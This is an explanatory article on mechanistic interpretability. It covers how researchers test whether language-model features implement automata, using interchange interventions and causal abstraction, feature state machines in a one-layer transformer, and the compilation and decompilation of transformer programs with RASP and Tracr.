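# Automata inside language models, and how to test whether features interact

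## What it means for a network to implement an automaton

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. A network's owners can read and change every number in it, but billions of numbers do not explain its behaviour, so researchers look for a shorter description that is still accurate. One candidate is the finite-state automaton, or state machine, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. In some language models, groups of internal units become active in such regular sequences that researchers have drawn them as automata. Such a drawing may describe the model's computation, or it may describe only a regularity in the text that the model handles by some other means.

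### The parity machine

The parity machine is about the smallest automaton that does anything useful. Its input is a string of 0s and 1s, and its state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts in the state even. The whole transition rule fits in a table:

| Current state | Next state if the symbol is 0 | Next state if the symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

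On the string 1 0 0 1 0, the machine passes through the states odd, odd, odd, even and even, and its output is even. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule as q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the t-th symbol and δ is the transition rule. The states and the transition rule form a semiautomaton. Adding a map from states to outputs makes it an automaton. For parity, the output is the name of the state.

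The machine carries forward only its state. The strings 1 0 0 and 1 1 1 both leave it in the odd state, so any continuation leads to the same output after either one. Because its number of states is fixed, no finite automaton can check whether brackets nested to any depth close properly. It would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets.

### Three meanings of "human-written automaton"

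A person can write a program and then put it into a network's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causal Abstraction* for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if both pairs match or both pairs differ. Their program is not an automaton, but it illustrates the idea. It compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They chose the weights by hand so that the network would carry out exactly these steps. The intended mechanism of such a network is known in advance, so an experimenter only has to check that the weights implement it.

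By contrast, a state diagram that a researcher draws after training is a hypothesis about a mechanism in weights that nobody designed. The researcher watched which units became active after which others, named them and joined them with arrows.

The phrase can also refer to a machine that would generate the text people write. For example, people write dates as a four-digit year, a two-digit month and a two-digit day, separated by hyphens. A small automaton describes this format exactly, but that is a fact about dates, not about any network. Any model that predicts dates well will probably have some units that are active in the year and others that are active in the month. These units will become active in the automaton's order whether or not any of them affects the next.

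### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings into each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from other positions (only earlier ones, in models that generate text). The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then does further computation at each position separately. The numbers the network computes on a particular input are called activations.

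A recurrent network, an older design, computes each hidden state from the previous hidden state and the next symbol, so it has the same form as the automaton's rule, q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). A transformer has no such loop within a single pass. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer may have as few as six layers while its input runs to thousands of tokens, so it cannot use one layer for each symbol. It can still reach the right states, for instance by computing parity in parallel.

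Text generation contains a loop. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A group of features could therefore move through the states of an automaton, with each state leading to the next through the token added to the text.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a describable property of the text, such as being inside a date. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers look for directions that combine many neurons. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half assigns a strength to every feature, and its second half adds up the features in those strengths.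 It is trained to reconstruct the activations closely while keeping most strengths at zero.

This training objective does not measure what the features do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a sparse autoencoder gives one compact description of the activations but does not show that this description is the only one or that its features correspond to concepts. Researchers often label features automatically and score each label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even on random structure. A feature's label is best read as a summary of when the feature is active.

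A circuit is a set of model components or features and the causal connections through which they produce a behaviour. An edge is a claimed direct connection from one feature to another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the smallest part of the model responsible for a behaviour from interpreting that part afterwards. Arrows have different meanings in diagrams of automata and circuits. In an automaton, the arrow from even to odd means that odd comes next if the symbol is 1, while an arrow between two features in a circuit means that changing the first would change the second. Two features that track the even and odd states can follow the automaton's arrow perfectly without having a circuit edge between them, because the incoming symbols drive both.

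### Three levels of evidence

Matching the parity machine's outputs is the weakest evidence that a network implements it. There are only 32 binary strings of five symbols, so a network could memorise the correct answer to each.

Better evidence would show the machine's states inside the network. The standard tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from activations. A researcher would run the network on many strings, record the activations after the third symbol, and train the probe to predict whether the first three symbols contained an even or an odd number of 1s. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

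*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a probe can find a value in a network that the network doesn't use. Its example is a network that adds three numbers and is small enough to check by hand. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the sum of all three. Only the unit with the full sum has a non-zero weight to the output. A probe will therefore recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from a unit that doesn't affect the output.

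Philosophers faced a related difficulty in defining what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the machine's states under which the transitions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how Hilary Putnam and John Searle responded with "triviality" arguments, in which they objected that far too many systems meet this condition. A cooling rock passes through a series of distinct physical states. If we label the first three odd and the next one even, the rock has "implemented" the parity machine's run on 1 0 0 1. But the labels don't specify what would have happened had a symbol been different. David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition, under which the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those in the machine.

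Testing a causal claim requires intervening, which is easy to do in a neural network. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to say which claims each kind of evidence can support. Matching outputs and accurate probes are both evidence of association, the lowest rung. In their running example, a chat model refuses harmful requests. The activations at some layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes something that affects both. More probing at the later layer could not rule this out, but changing the activations there and observing the output could.

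Ablation is the bluntest intervention. The experimenter removes the contribution of a component or feature, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures what changes. If accuracy on parity collapses, the component mattered, but the experimenter still does not know what it carried. Removing either a unit that holds the parity state or a unit that holds a copy of the third symbol could cause the collapse.

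Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input and measures the change in output. The patched value is therefore one that the network does produce on some input. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a proposed high-level program predicts the exact output that should follow. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that researchers sometimes use the two names for the same operation. The distinction still matters because many mechanisms could change the output, but far fewer would change it to the value that the program gives.

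### An interchange intervention on parity

In this example, the network processes the base string 1 0 0 1 0, and the experimenter takes a replacement state from the source string 1 1 0 0 0. The swap happens after the third symbol.

| Position | Base symbol | Base state | Source symbol | Source state | Base run with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd | 1 | odd | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | 1 | even | odd |
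| 3 | 0 | odd | 0 | even | **even** (from the source) |
| 4 | 1 | even | 0 | even | odd |
| 5 | 0 | even | 0 | even | odd |

Both strings contain two 1s, so both ordinary runs end in even. With the swap, the automaton continues from even through the base string's last two symbols, 1 and 0, and ends in odd, so the network should also output odd after the same swap. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold the state after the third symbol. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, overwrites the same activations with the recorded values, and lets the computation finish. If the network outputs odd, that answer cannot have been copied from either string's ordinary run, because both of those ended in even.

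A swap that should leave the output unchanged is just as informative. If the source is 1 1 1 0 0, its state after three symbols is odd, the same as the base's, so the output should stay even, although the answer for the full source string is odd.

A network that stored the number of 1s so far, and determined whether it was even or odd only at the end, would also pass. In the last example, it would receive a count of 3 in place of 1, add the remaining 1, get 4 and answer even. The parity machine is still a true description of that network, though it omits the exact count. Passing the test shows that the network keeps at least the distinction the automaton needs, but not whether it keeps more.

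### Right answers from the wrong wiring

Geiger and colleagues give a pair of logic circuits that closely fit the parity machine. Both take four binary inputs. In one, a gate B1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, a gate B2 does the same for the last two, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 agree. C is therefore 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even. B1 is the parity machine's state after two symbols, with 1 standing for even.

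The other circuit has a gate D1 that computes the same thing as B1, but its output copies another gate, D2, which computes the answer directly from all four inputs. The two circuits agree on all 16 inputs, and a probe would read the state after two symbols from D1 as accurately as from B1. Both circuits answer even on the base input 1 0 0 1, where the state after two symbols is odd. If we replace that state with the even one from 1 1 0 0, B1 changes from 0 to 1 and disagrees with B2, so the output becomes odd, as the automaton requires. In the other circuit, D1 also changes from 0 to 1, but the output stays even because D1 isn't connected to it.

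The adding network fails in the same way. The program adds the first two numbers and then adds the last. If we replace the intermediate sum in 1, 2, 3 with the one from 4, 5, 6, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network with the idle unit still outputs 6. A transformer could easily fail this way too, since attention at the last token can gather all the symbols directly and bypass whatever the third position holds.

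### Causal abstraction

One successful swap is one data point. The general relation that researchers want to establish is causal abstraction, which holds when interventions on a network match the corresponding interventions on a simpler program. Geiger and colleagues write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_{ω(i)}).

L is the network, H is the program and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the corresponding intervention on the program, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the program's variables. The equation holds when intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the program with it. The alignment map is the function that specifies which activations stand for which variable. In the simplest case, it assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between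 groups, and ignores the remaining neurons.

A network's values have to be translated into a program's because the network computes with real numbers, while the program may have only true and false. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which an output above zero means true. On the input 0, 1, the network outputs −1.2, which means false. Overwriting a hidden value of −0.34 with 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which means true.

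For the hand-built hierarchical equality network of 2023, the equation holds without exception. Each input consists of four shapes, and each shape is one of three kinds, so there are 81 possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues count 6,561 interchange interventions with one source input and 531,441 with two, and supply code that verifies that the equation holds. When researchers trained a network on the same task, the program was not apparent from the weights, and no grouping of neurons satisfied the equation. A learned rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates revealed the program's variables, each as a direction spread over many neurons.

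This success raises the question of how much translation to allow. The circuit with the idle gate becomes equivalent to the other one if "setting B1" may mean rewriting the function that D2 computes. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a chosen class of translations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and the subtitle of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also questions whether it is enough.

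Trained networks rarely match a program exactly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call partial faithfulness the typical problem in practice, and address it by using different simple programs to describe the network on different inputs. The usual measure of how closely a program and a network match is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of matched interventions on which the two give the same output.

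That proportion depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter includes. If base and source are always the same input, it equals ordinary accuracy and tests nothing inside the network. With random parity strings, base and source are in the same state about half the time, and in those cases the swap should leave the output unchanged. A network whose state unit has no effect on the output would therefore score about 50 per cent.

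In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by requiring swaps that ought to change the answer. They studied BERT, a transformer they had trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, on sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". It scored 88.5 per cent on the test set. They hypothesised that BERT works out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and builds its answer from those relations, and they tested this on a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. For almost every phrase type, they found a sizeable subset of examples within which all swaps gave the predicted answers, though never the full set. For the object phrase, the best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Using probes, they found the same information at nearly every location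 they tried, but their interventions showed it affecting the answer at only a few.

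## Features that trigger one another through generated text

Researchers use interchange interventions to look for an automaton's state inside a single run of the network on fixed text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a different kind of state machine, in which one feature leads to the next through a token that the model writes. The team found these state machines in a transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. The transformer has one attention layer followed by one MLP of 512 neurons.

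They then trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP's activations. The strength of feature i is

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i,

where x is the list of 512 activations at one position, W_e, b_d and b_e are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They repeated this with dictionaries of different sizes. Run A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5 has 131,072. A label such as A/0/45 means feature 45 of run A/0.

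Very little computation follows the MLP in a one-layer model, so each feature has an almost linear effect on the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can therefore list, for every feature, the tokens on which it is active and the tokens it makes more likely. In the Anthropic diagrams, an arrow from one feature to another means that the first makes certain tokens more likely and the second is active on those tokens.

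### The assemblies

Bricken and colleagues say their examples come from A/0, except for a memorised phrase that appears only in larger dictionaries. The simplest feature assembly has one member. For example, A/0/45 is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits, and it raises the probability of plausible continuations such as `Qg` and `zA`. If the model samples one of these, the feature is active again at the next position, which the diagram shows as a single state with an arrow back to itself.

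Two features together produce variable names such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`, in which capitalized words alternate with underscores. A/0/207 is active on text in capitals and A/0/358 on underscores.

Similar pairs of features occur for characters outside the Latin alphabet, because the tokenizer often splits one character into two pieces. One feature is active on first pieces and another on second pieces. For the Tamil letter ண, the first piece is `\xe0\xae`, which roughly specifies a block of the Unicode character table, and the second is `\xa3`, which specifies the character within that block.

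In Chinese, many common characters have their own token, while others are split into two. After a complete character or a second piece, the next token can be another complete character or a new first piece. One feature is active on both complete characters and second pieces because the same tokens can follow them. The other feature is active only on first pieces and makes second pieces more likely. Similarly, the parity machine is in the same state after 1 0 0 and 1 1 1 because the same continuations can follow both.

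The system for HTML, the markup language of web pages, has four features on its main path:

| Feature | Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/20 | the opening of a tag | tag names |
| A/0/0 | tag names | the close of a tag |
| A/0/30 | the close of a tag | whitespace |
| A/0/494 | whitespace | the opening of a new tag |

The four features would typically produce text like `<div>\n\t\t<span>`, where `\n` is a line break and `\t` a tab. The diagram is incomplete even for simple pages, because A/0/0 can also lead to `href`, which introduces a link address inside the tag, and none of the four features covers what happens next.

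Another group of features handles logs of IRC, an old internet chat system, and would generate lines such as `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`. In larger dictionaries such as A/4, Bricken and colleagues also found a series of features that together reproduce part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase is standard in open-source software licences, so it probably appeared many times in the training data. These features form a chain, each responding to a very specific point in one fixed text.

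### A larger dictionary gives a different machine

The base64 loop does not persist in larger dictionaries. In A/1, three features cover what A/0/45 covered alone. A/1/2357 is active mostly on letters, A/1/2364 mostly on digits, and A/1/1544 on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text characters. A/2 has many more base64 features.

This adds detail and also changes which transitions the diagram allows. With one state, any base64 token can follow any other, but the digit feature in A/1 supports digits much less than the letter feature does. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. A diagram drawn from A/1 would therefore have a very weak arrow from the digit state to itself, which has no counterpart in the A/0 diagram.

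Bricken and colleagues compared the activations of features across runs and found that features merge as well as split, so grouping the states of the larger diagram would not always give back the smaller one. The number of splits also grows quickly. A/0/341 is active mainly on "the" in mathematical prose and supports words like "denominator" and "remainder". A/2 has a separate feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which supports "dataset" and "classifier". A/4 has over a hundred features that respond primarily to "the" in different contexts, and each would be a state with its own outgoing arrows.

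No dictionary size is an obvious place to stop. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, though they also allow that the "correct" number of features may not be well defined. Larger dictionaries do keep more of the computation. When they replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, A/1 preserved 79 per cent of the MLP's reduction in loss, and A/5, the largest, preserved 94.5 per cent. They advise caution about such percentages. Still, the dictionaries that give diagrams small enough to draw leave out the most computation, and the number of states in a diagram depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

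### Why the features cannot affect one another inside the network

Only attention moves information between positions, and this model's one attention layer comes before the MLP, where the features are. A feature's contribution at position t therefore directly affects only the logits at position t.

Running the model again on the longer text does not change this. At position t + 1, attention reads the vectors of earlier positions as they stood before the MLP, when they depended only on which tokens were there and in what order. The activity of feature j at the next position is thus a function of the text alone:

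f_j(t+1) = g_j(x_1, …, x_t, x_{t+1}),

where x_1 to x_{t+1} are the tokens. No earlier feature appears on the right-hand side. If an experimenter ablates feature i at position t and holds the text fixed, the effect on feature j is exactly zero, for every pair of features and every text. The architecture guarantees this result, and an experiment that found anything else would have a bug in it.

If the model samples the next token, the ablation can have an effect. Let p(v) be the probability of token v. The expected activity of feature j at the next position is

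E[f_j(t+1)] = Σ_v p(v) g_j(x_1, …, x_t, v).

Ablating feature i changes p, the probability of each token, but does not change g_j, how active feature j is on each token. The strength of an arrow from i to j therefore depends on how much feature i shifts each token's probability and how active feature j is on that token.

Bricken and colleagues measured these two quantities separately. For the first, they ran the model on existing text, subtracted a feature's contribution from the MLP activations throughout, and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. For the second, they collected examples of text on which each feature was active. The formula shows that, in this model, the two measurements are enough to draw an arrow from one feature to another for a single step, provided that both use the same text. Doing the same in a deeper model would be risky.

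### Ablation with sampled and forced tokens

In this example with invented numbers, the text is `ARRAY` and the capitals feature has activity 2.0. Each unit of activity adds 0.9 to the underscore's logit and leaves other tokens' logits unchanged. The model gives the underscore a probability of 0.60. Ablating the capitals feature lowers the underscore's logit by 1.8, which divides its odds by about 6, from 1.5 to 0.25, so its probability falls to 0.20. The underscore feature has activity 5.0 if the next token is an underscore and 0 otherwise.

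| | Capitals feature intact | Capitals feature ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an underscore | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Expected activity of the underscore feature, next token sampled | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Activity with the next token forced to be an underscore | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Activity with the next token forced to be `S` | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the capitals feature affects the underscore feature only through the choice of token. Removing the capitals feature cuts the underscore feature's expected activity by two thirds, but forcing the token removes this effect. An experimenter who ablated features only on existing text would therefore conclude that the two were unrelated. Only watching the features during generation would not separate the effect from their ordinary co-occurrence in text.

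The experimenter has to sample tokens from the model's output distribution. If they always took the most likely token, an ablation that lowered the underscore's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 might leave it in first place, and they would measure no effect. For one step, the experimenter can avoid sampling noise by computing the sum over the vocabulary, but longer chains require many sampled continuations. For the HTML system, one could ablate A/0/20 just after an opening bracket, let the model write several more tokens, and count how often A/0/494 becomes active. One could then repeat the ablation while forcing the tokens from an unablated run.

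Testing for a loop, in which a feature triggers itself through the generated text, requires ablating the feature at only one position. Ablating the base64 feature at every position would make its later activity zero by definition. Pinning a feature throughout sampling also fixes its later activity. Bricken and colleagues pinned features at high values in this way. In one experiment, they started from the text 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10 and held a feature for Arabic script at its maximum observed value. Across such experiments, they found that the generated text matched the pinned feature's interpretation, which is good evidence that the feature affects the output. To show that it excites itself, one would release it after a token or two and see whether the new text kept it active.

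A control feature with a matched effect on the output shows that the arrow depends little on the particular pair of features. Suppose that a feature for headings is also active on `ARRAY`, and that ablating it instead lowers the underscore's probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The expected activity of the underscore feature again falls from 3.0 to 1.0. It would fall by the same amount if the experimenter lowered the underscore's probability to 0.20 by editing its logit directly, without changing any feature. In a one-layer model, any two interventions that produce the same output probabilities have the same effect on the next position. The capitals feature is special only because it is the feature that usually raises the underscore's probability in this kind of text.

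The control of forcing the token could give a different result in deeper models, because a feature in an early layer can affect later positions through attention in the layers above it. Its effect may then persist when the token is forced, and two features with equal effects on the next token may have unequal effects on what comes after, so edges between layers need separate tests.

### Whether the state is more than the last token

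In the parity machine, the last symbol does not determine the state, since the machine can be in either the even or the odd state after reading a 0. In a simpler automaton, where δ(q, σ) is the same for every state q, the state is only a label for the last symbol and holds no information about earlier symbols. The diagram of such an automaton is a table of which kinds of token tend to follow which.

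Small dictionaries give the cleanest diagrams but are also the most likely to produce such labels. Bricken and colleagues found that dictionaries with few features contain many features that are active on only one token, apparently on every instance of it. This puzzled them, because the model could get the same result from simple statistics of token pairs without using the MLP. They again explain this by splitting, in which the model has many features for the token in different contexts and a small dictionary combines them.

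They also ran an untrained control, in which they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained a new dictionary on the resulting network. This dictionary had even more single-token features. Like the units that follow the format of a date, such features can become active in the right order because the text has that order. But the shuffled network's features did not have sensible effects on the output. When a language model used explanations of features to judge which tokens they should make likely, its median accuracy was 0.74 for A/1 and 0.5, the level of guessing, for the shuffled network. The effects of features on the next token are therefore better evidence for an assembly than the order in which the features become active.

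Features in larger models also often depend on single tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76 per cent of the features in layer 8 of one set of sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) calls a feature highly token-dependent if 30 tokens account for more than half of its total activation. Between 30 and 78 per cent of the top-ranked features met this definition, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature can depend heavily on a few tokens and still respond to context, so these figures do not show that the last-token explanation is correct for any particular assembly, but they make it the first explanation to rule out.

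An experimenter can test whether a feature depends on earlier text by keeping the last token and changing what came before it. For the snake-case system, this could mean comparing the underscore in `MAX_` with the underscore in `max_`. If A/0/358 is equally active on both and raises the probability of capitals equally after both, it marks only the underscore. If it is active only after capitals, it carries at least some information about the earlier text. The experimenter could also compare two different histories that put the proposed automaton in the same state. After the same next token, both should lead to the same feature and similar predictions.

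Some of the Anthropic examples seem likely to pass the first comparison. An opening angle bracket comes before a tag name in HTML but before a nickname in a chat log. Bricken and colleagues describe A/0/20 as a feature for that bracket in HTML specifically, so its activity depends on more than the bracket. But the model gets this extra information by attending to the earlier text again at each position, not from the feature that was active one step before. An automaton's transition rule may still describe the sequence of features correctly, although no mechanism in the network takes the previous state as an input.

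### Could training make features work together?

Bricken and colleagues write that the assemblies "aren't circuits in the conventional sense" and that the model did not learn the features so that they would work together. During ordinary training, the model predicts existing text instead of generating its own, and its loss at each position depends on the probability it assigned to the real next token. The capitals feature comes to favour underscores because underscores follow capitals in the data. The loss at that position does not depend on whether another feature will respond to the underscore.

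They conjecture that reinforcement learning could be different. In this kind of training, the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for the result, so an early token can be valuable because of what the model later does with it. A feature that favours some token and a feature that responds to that token could then adapt to each other, and become a circuit whose parts communicate through the text. (Researchers have also trained models directly to write out their states, which creates a channel of this kind on purpose.)

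No direct test of this conjecture appears to exist as of October 2026. The closest work, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), compares features before and after reinforcement learning. It uses one sparse autoencoder, trained on pooled activations from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and from its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Because the dictionary is shared, each feature is the same direction throughout, which avoids the problem of a diagram that changes with the dictionary. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the boundaries between reasoning steps.

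Adding the strengthened directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent. The model after reinforcement learning reached 17.5 per cent. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. Most of the gain came from formatting. The share of answers with the required wrapper rose from 9.2 to 60.0 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly.

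Features that mark the start of a new step are natural candidates for an assembly that runs through text. Du and colleagues measured how much each feature changed and how it affected the answers, but they did not test whether one strengthened feature now makes the tokens that activate another more likely. They took the activations for their dictionary at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also identified a set of arithmetic features whose removal hurt accuracy, but adding the features' directions to the original model recovered little of the gain. They inferred that reasoning needs a computation sustained over time, which could be either a loop through the text or a computation that stays inside the network.

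Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features just before the word that both predict it and shape the reasoning afterwards. It leaves open the full circuit, including how features depend on one another across layers. The model it studied was distilled, so it had learned from a reasoning model's written answers and not from rewards of its own. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) finds that a direction computed from a base model's activations can make the reasoning model backtrack, and that a direct boost to "wait" and "but" does not explain the effect. This suggests that fine-tuning made use of something the base model already had. Neither paper shows that the features leading to "wait" and the features responding to it adapted to each other.

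A direct test would have to intervene during training, by running reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once normally and once with the responding feature disabled throughout. If the feature that favours the token grows stronger only in the normal run, the two features adapted to each other. If it grows equally in both runs, the reward favoured that token for some other reason. A third run, with an unrelated but equally active feature disabled, would be needed to check that the difference does not come simply from damaging the model.

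## Programs compiled into weights and programs recovered from them

The Anthropic diagrams may describe regularities in text better than they describe the model. Some networks, by contrast, certainly contain a human-written program, because researchers put it there. Geiger and colleagues chose each weight by hand to compute hierarchical equality, but a compiler can translate a program into weights automatically. Researchers have also done the reverse, starting with a trained network and extracting a program that nobody wrote.

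### A programming language for transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021. Its variables are sequences with one value per input position. On the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does. For example, `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. Moving information between positions takes two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of 1s and 0s marking where each position should read from. Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions. If a position selects the first two entries of [10, 20, 30], aggregate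 gives it 15.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give a four-line program that sorts a list of numbers without duplicates. With the variables renamed, it is:

```
not_larger = select(tokens, tokens, <=)
place      = selector_width(not_larger)
source     = select(place, indices, ==)
result     = aggregate(source, tokens)
```

The first line marks, for each number, all the numbers that are no larger than it, including itself. The operation `selector_width` counts the marks, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. In the third line, each position selects the number that belongs there, and the last line copies that number over. On the input 30, 10, 20, counting positions from 1, the program does the following:

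| Position | Number | Numbers no larger than it | Its place | Position to read from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30, 10, 20 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10, 20 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

None of these operations runs through a string one symbol at a time, so the parity machine's transition rule has no direct translation into RASP. A short program can still compute parity by counting the 1s and taking the remainder after division by 2:

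```
ones   = selector_width(select(tokens, 1, ==))
parity = ones % 2
```

This gives the machine's final state without passing through the earlier ones.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It uses one elementwise operation to mark each x with a 1 and one select-aggregate pair to average the marks.

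The compiler first turns the program into a graph with one node for each operation. It then lists the values each node could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. It converts each node separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table for categorical inputs and approximates the function with straight-line segments for numerical ones. A select operation becomes the weights that set where an attention head reads from, and the matching aggregate becomes the weights that set what the head copies.

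The compiler then assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to every other variable's, and never reuses them. Finally, it combines the blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

The model that computes the fraction of x's has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether a token is x, and one holds the fraction. The program needs one MLP followed by one attention head, but the architecture always begins with attention and ends with an MLP. The compiled model therefore has two attention layers and two MLPs, and the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

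The finite list of values also limits what compilation guarantees. In a compiled version of the parity program, the remainder step would be a lookup table with one entry for each possible count. The model would be correct for inputs up to the maximum length its designer chose, but the table would have no entries for counts above that length.

### What compiled models can test

Researchers can check an interpretability method's explanation of a compiled model against the program it was compiled from, whereas a trained network usually has no known answer to check against. Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to test probes, gradient-based attribution methods, and causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In the sorting model, for example, the first attention layer and the first MLP compute each number's place, and the second attention layer moves the numbers. A circuit-finding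 method should report the edges from the first computation to the second, and researchers can count any others as errors.

Compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones. Each variable has its own directions, so a method that examines one direction at a time will do well. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not necessarily realistic, though training could in principle produce the same weights.

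To make the models more realistic, they compressed them by inserting a matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the other weights and trained the matrix to preserve both the model's output and the computation in each layer. The compressed models dropped features that the program did not need and stored the less important of the remaining features in overlapping directions. This overlap, called superposition, often occurs in trained transformers.

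Even so, the training objective forced the compressed models to keep the program's intermediate steps, while ordinary training rewards only the output. There is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it fails on compiled models, but one that works on them may still fail on an ordinarily trained model.

### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train transformers in the standard way. They rewrite each whole network as a program that computes the same function, then remove as much of the program as they can.

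Their language is a dialect called D-RASP. It starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token and the position number at each place in the text. Its select operation returns a score instead of a 0 or 1:

α(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(s).

Here, i is the position that reads, s is a position it might read from, v_q and v_k are the variables to compare, and the matrix A holds a score for every pair of values. Aggregate converts the scores into attention weights and takes a weighted average. Elementwise operations can use any function, and the final operation, `project`, converts variables into scores for each possible next token.

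The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum. At the input, each position's vector is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head multiplies two such vectors to get a score, so the score splits into four terms, one for each pairing of a part from the reading position with a part from the position it reads. Each term becomes one select operation. The head's output also splits into two parts, each of which becomes an aggregate. A transformer with one layer and one head therefore gives a program of 13 lines, with four selects, two aggregates, one elementwise operation for the MLP, five projections and a last line that adds up the scores.

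Layer normalisation interferes with this splitting because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its own entries, so the size of every part depends on all the other parts. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant, which makes the step linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, a D-RASP program computes exactly the same function, and they show how to construct it from the weights. In practice, they accept a close approximation.

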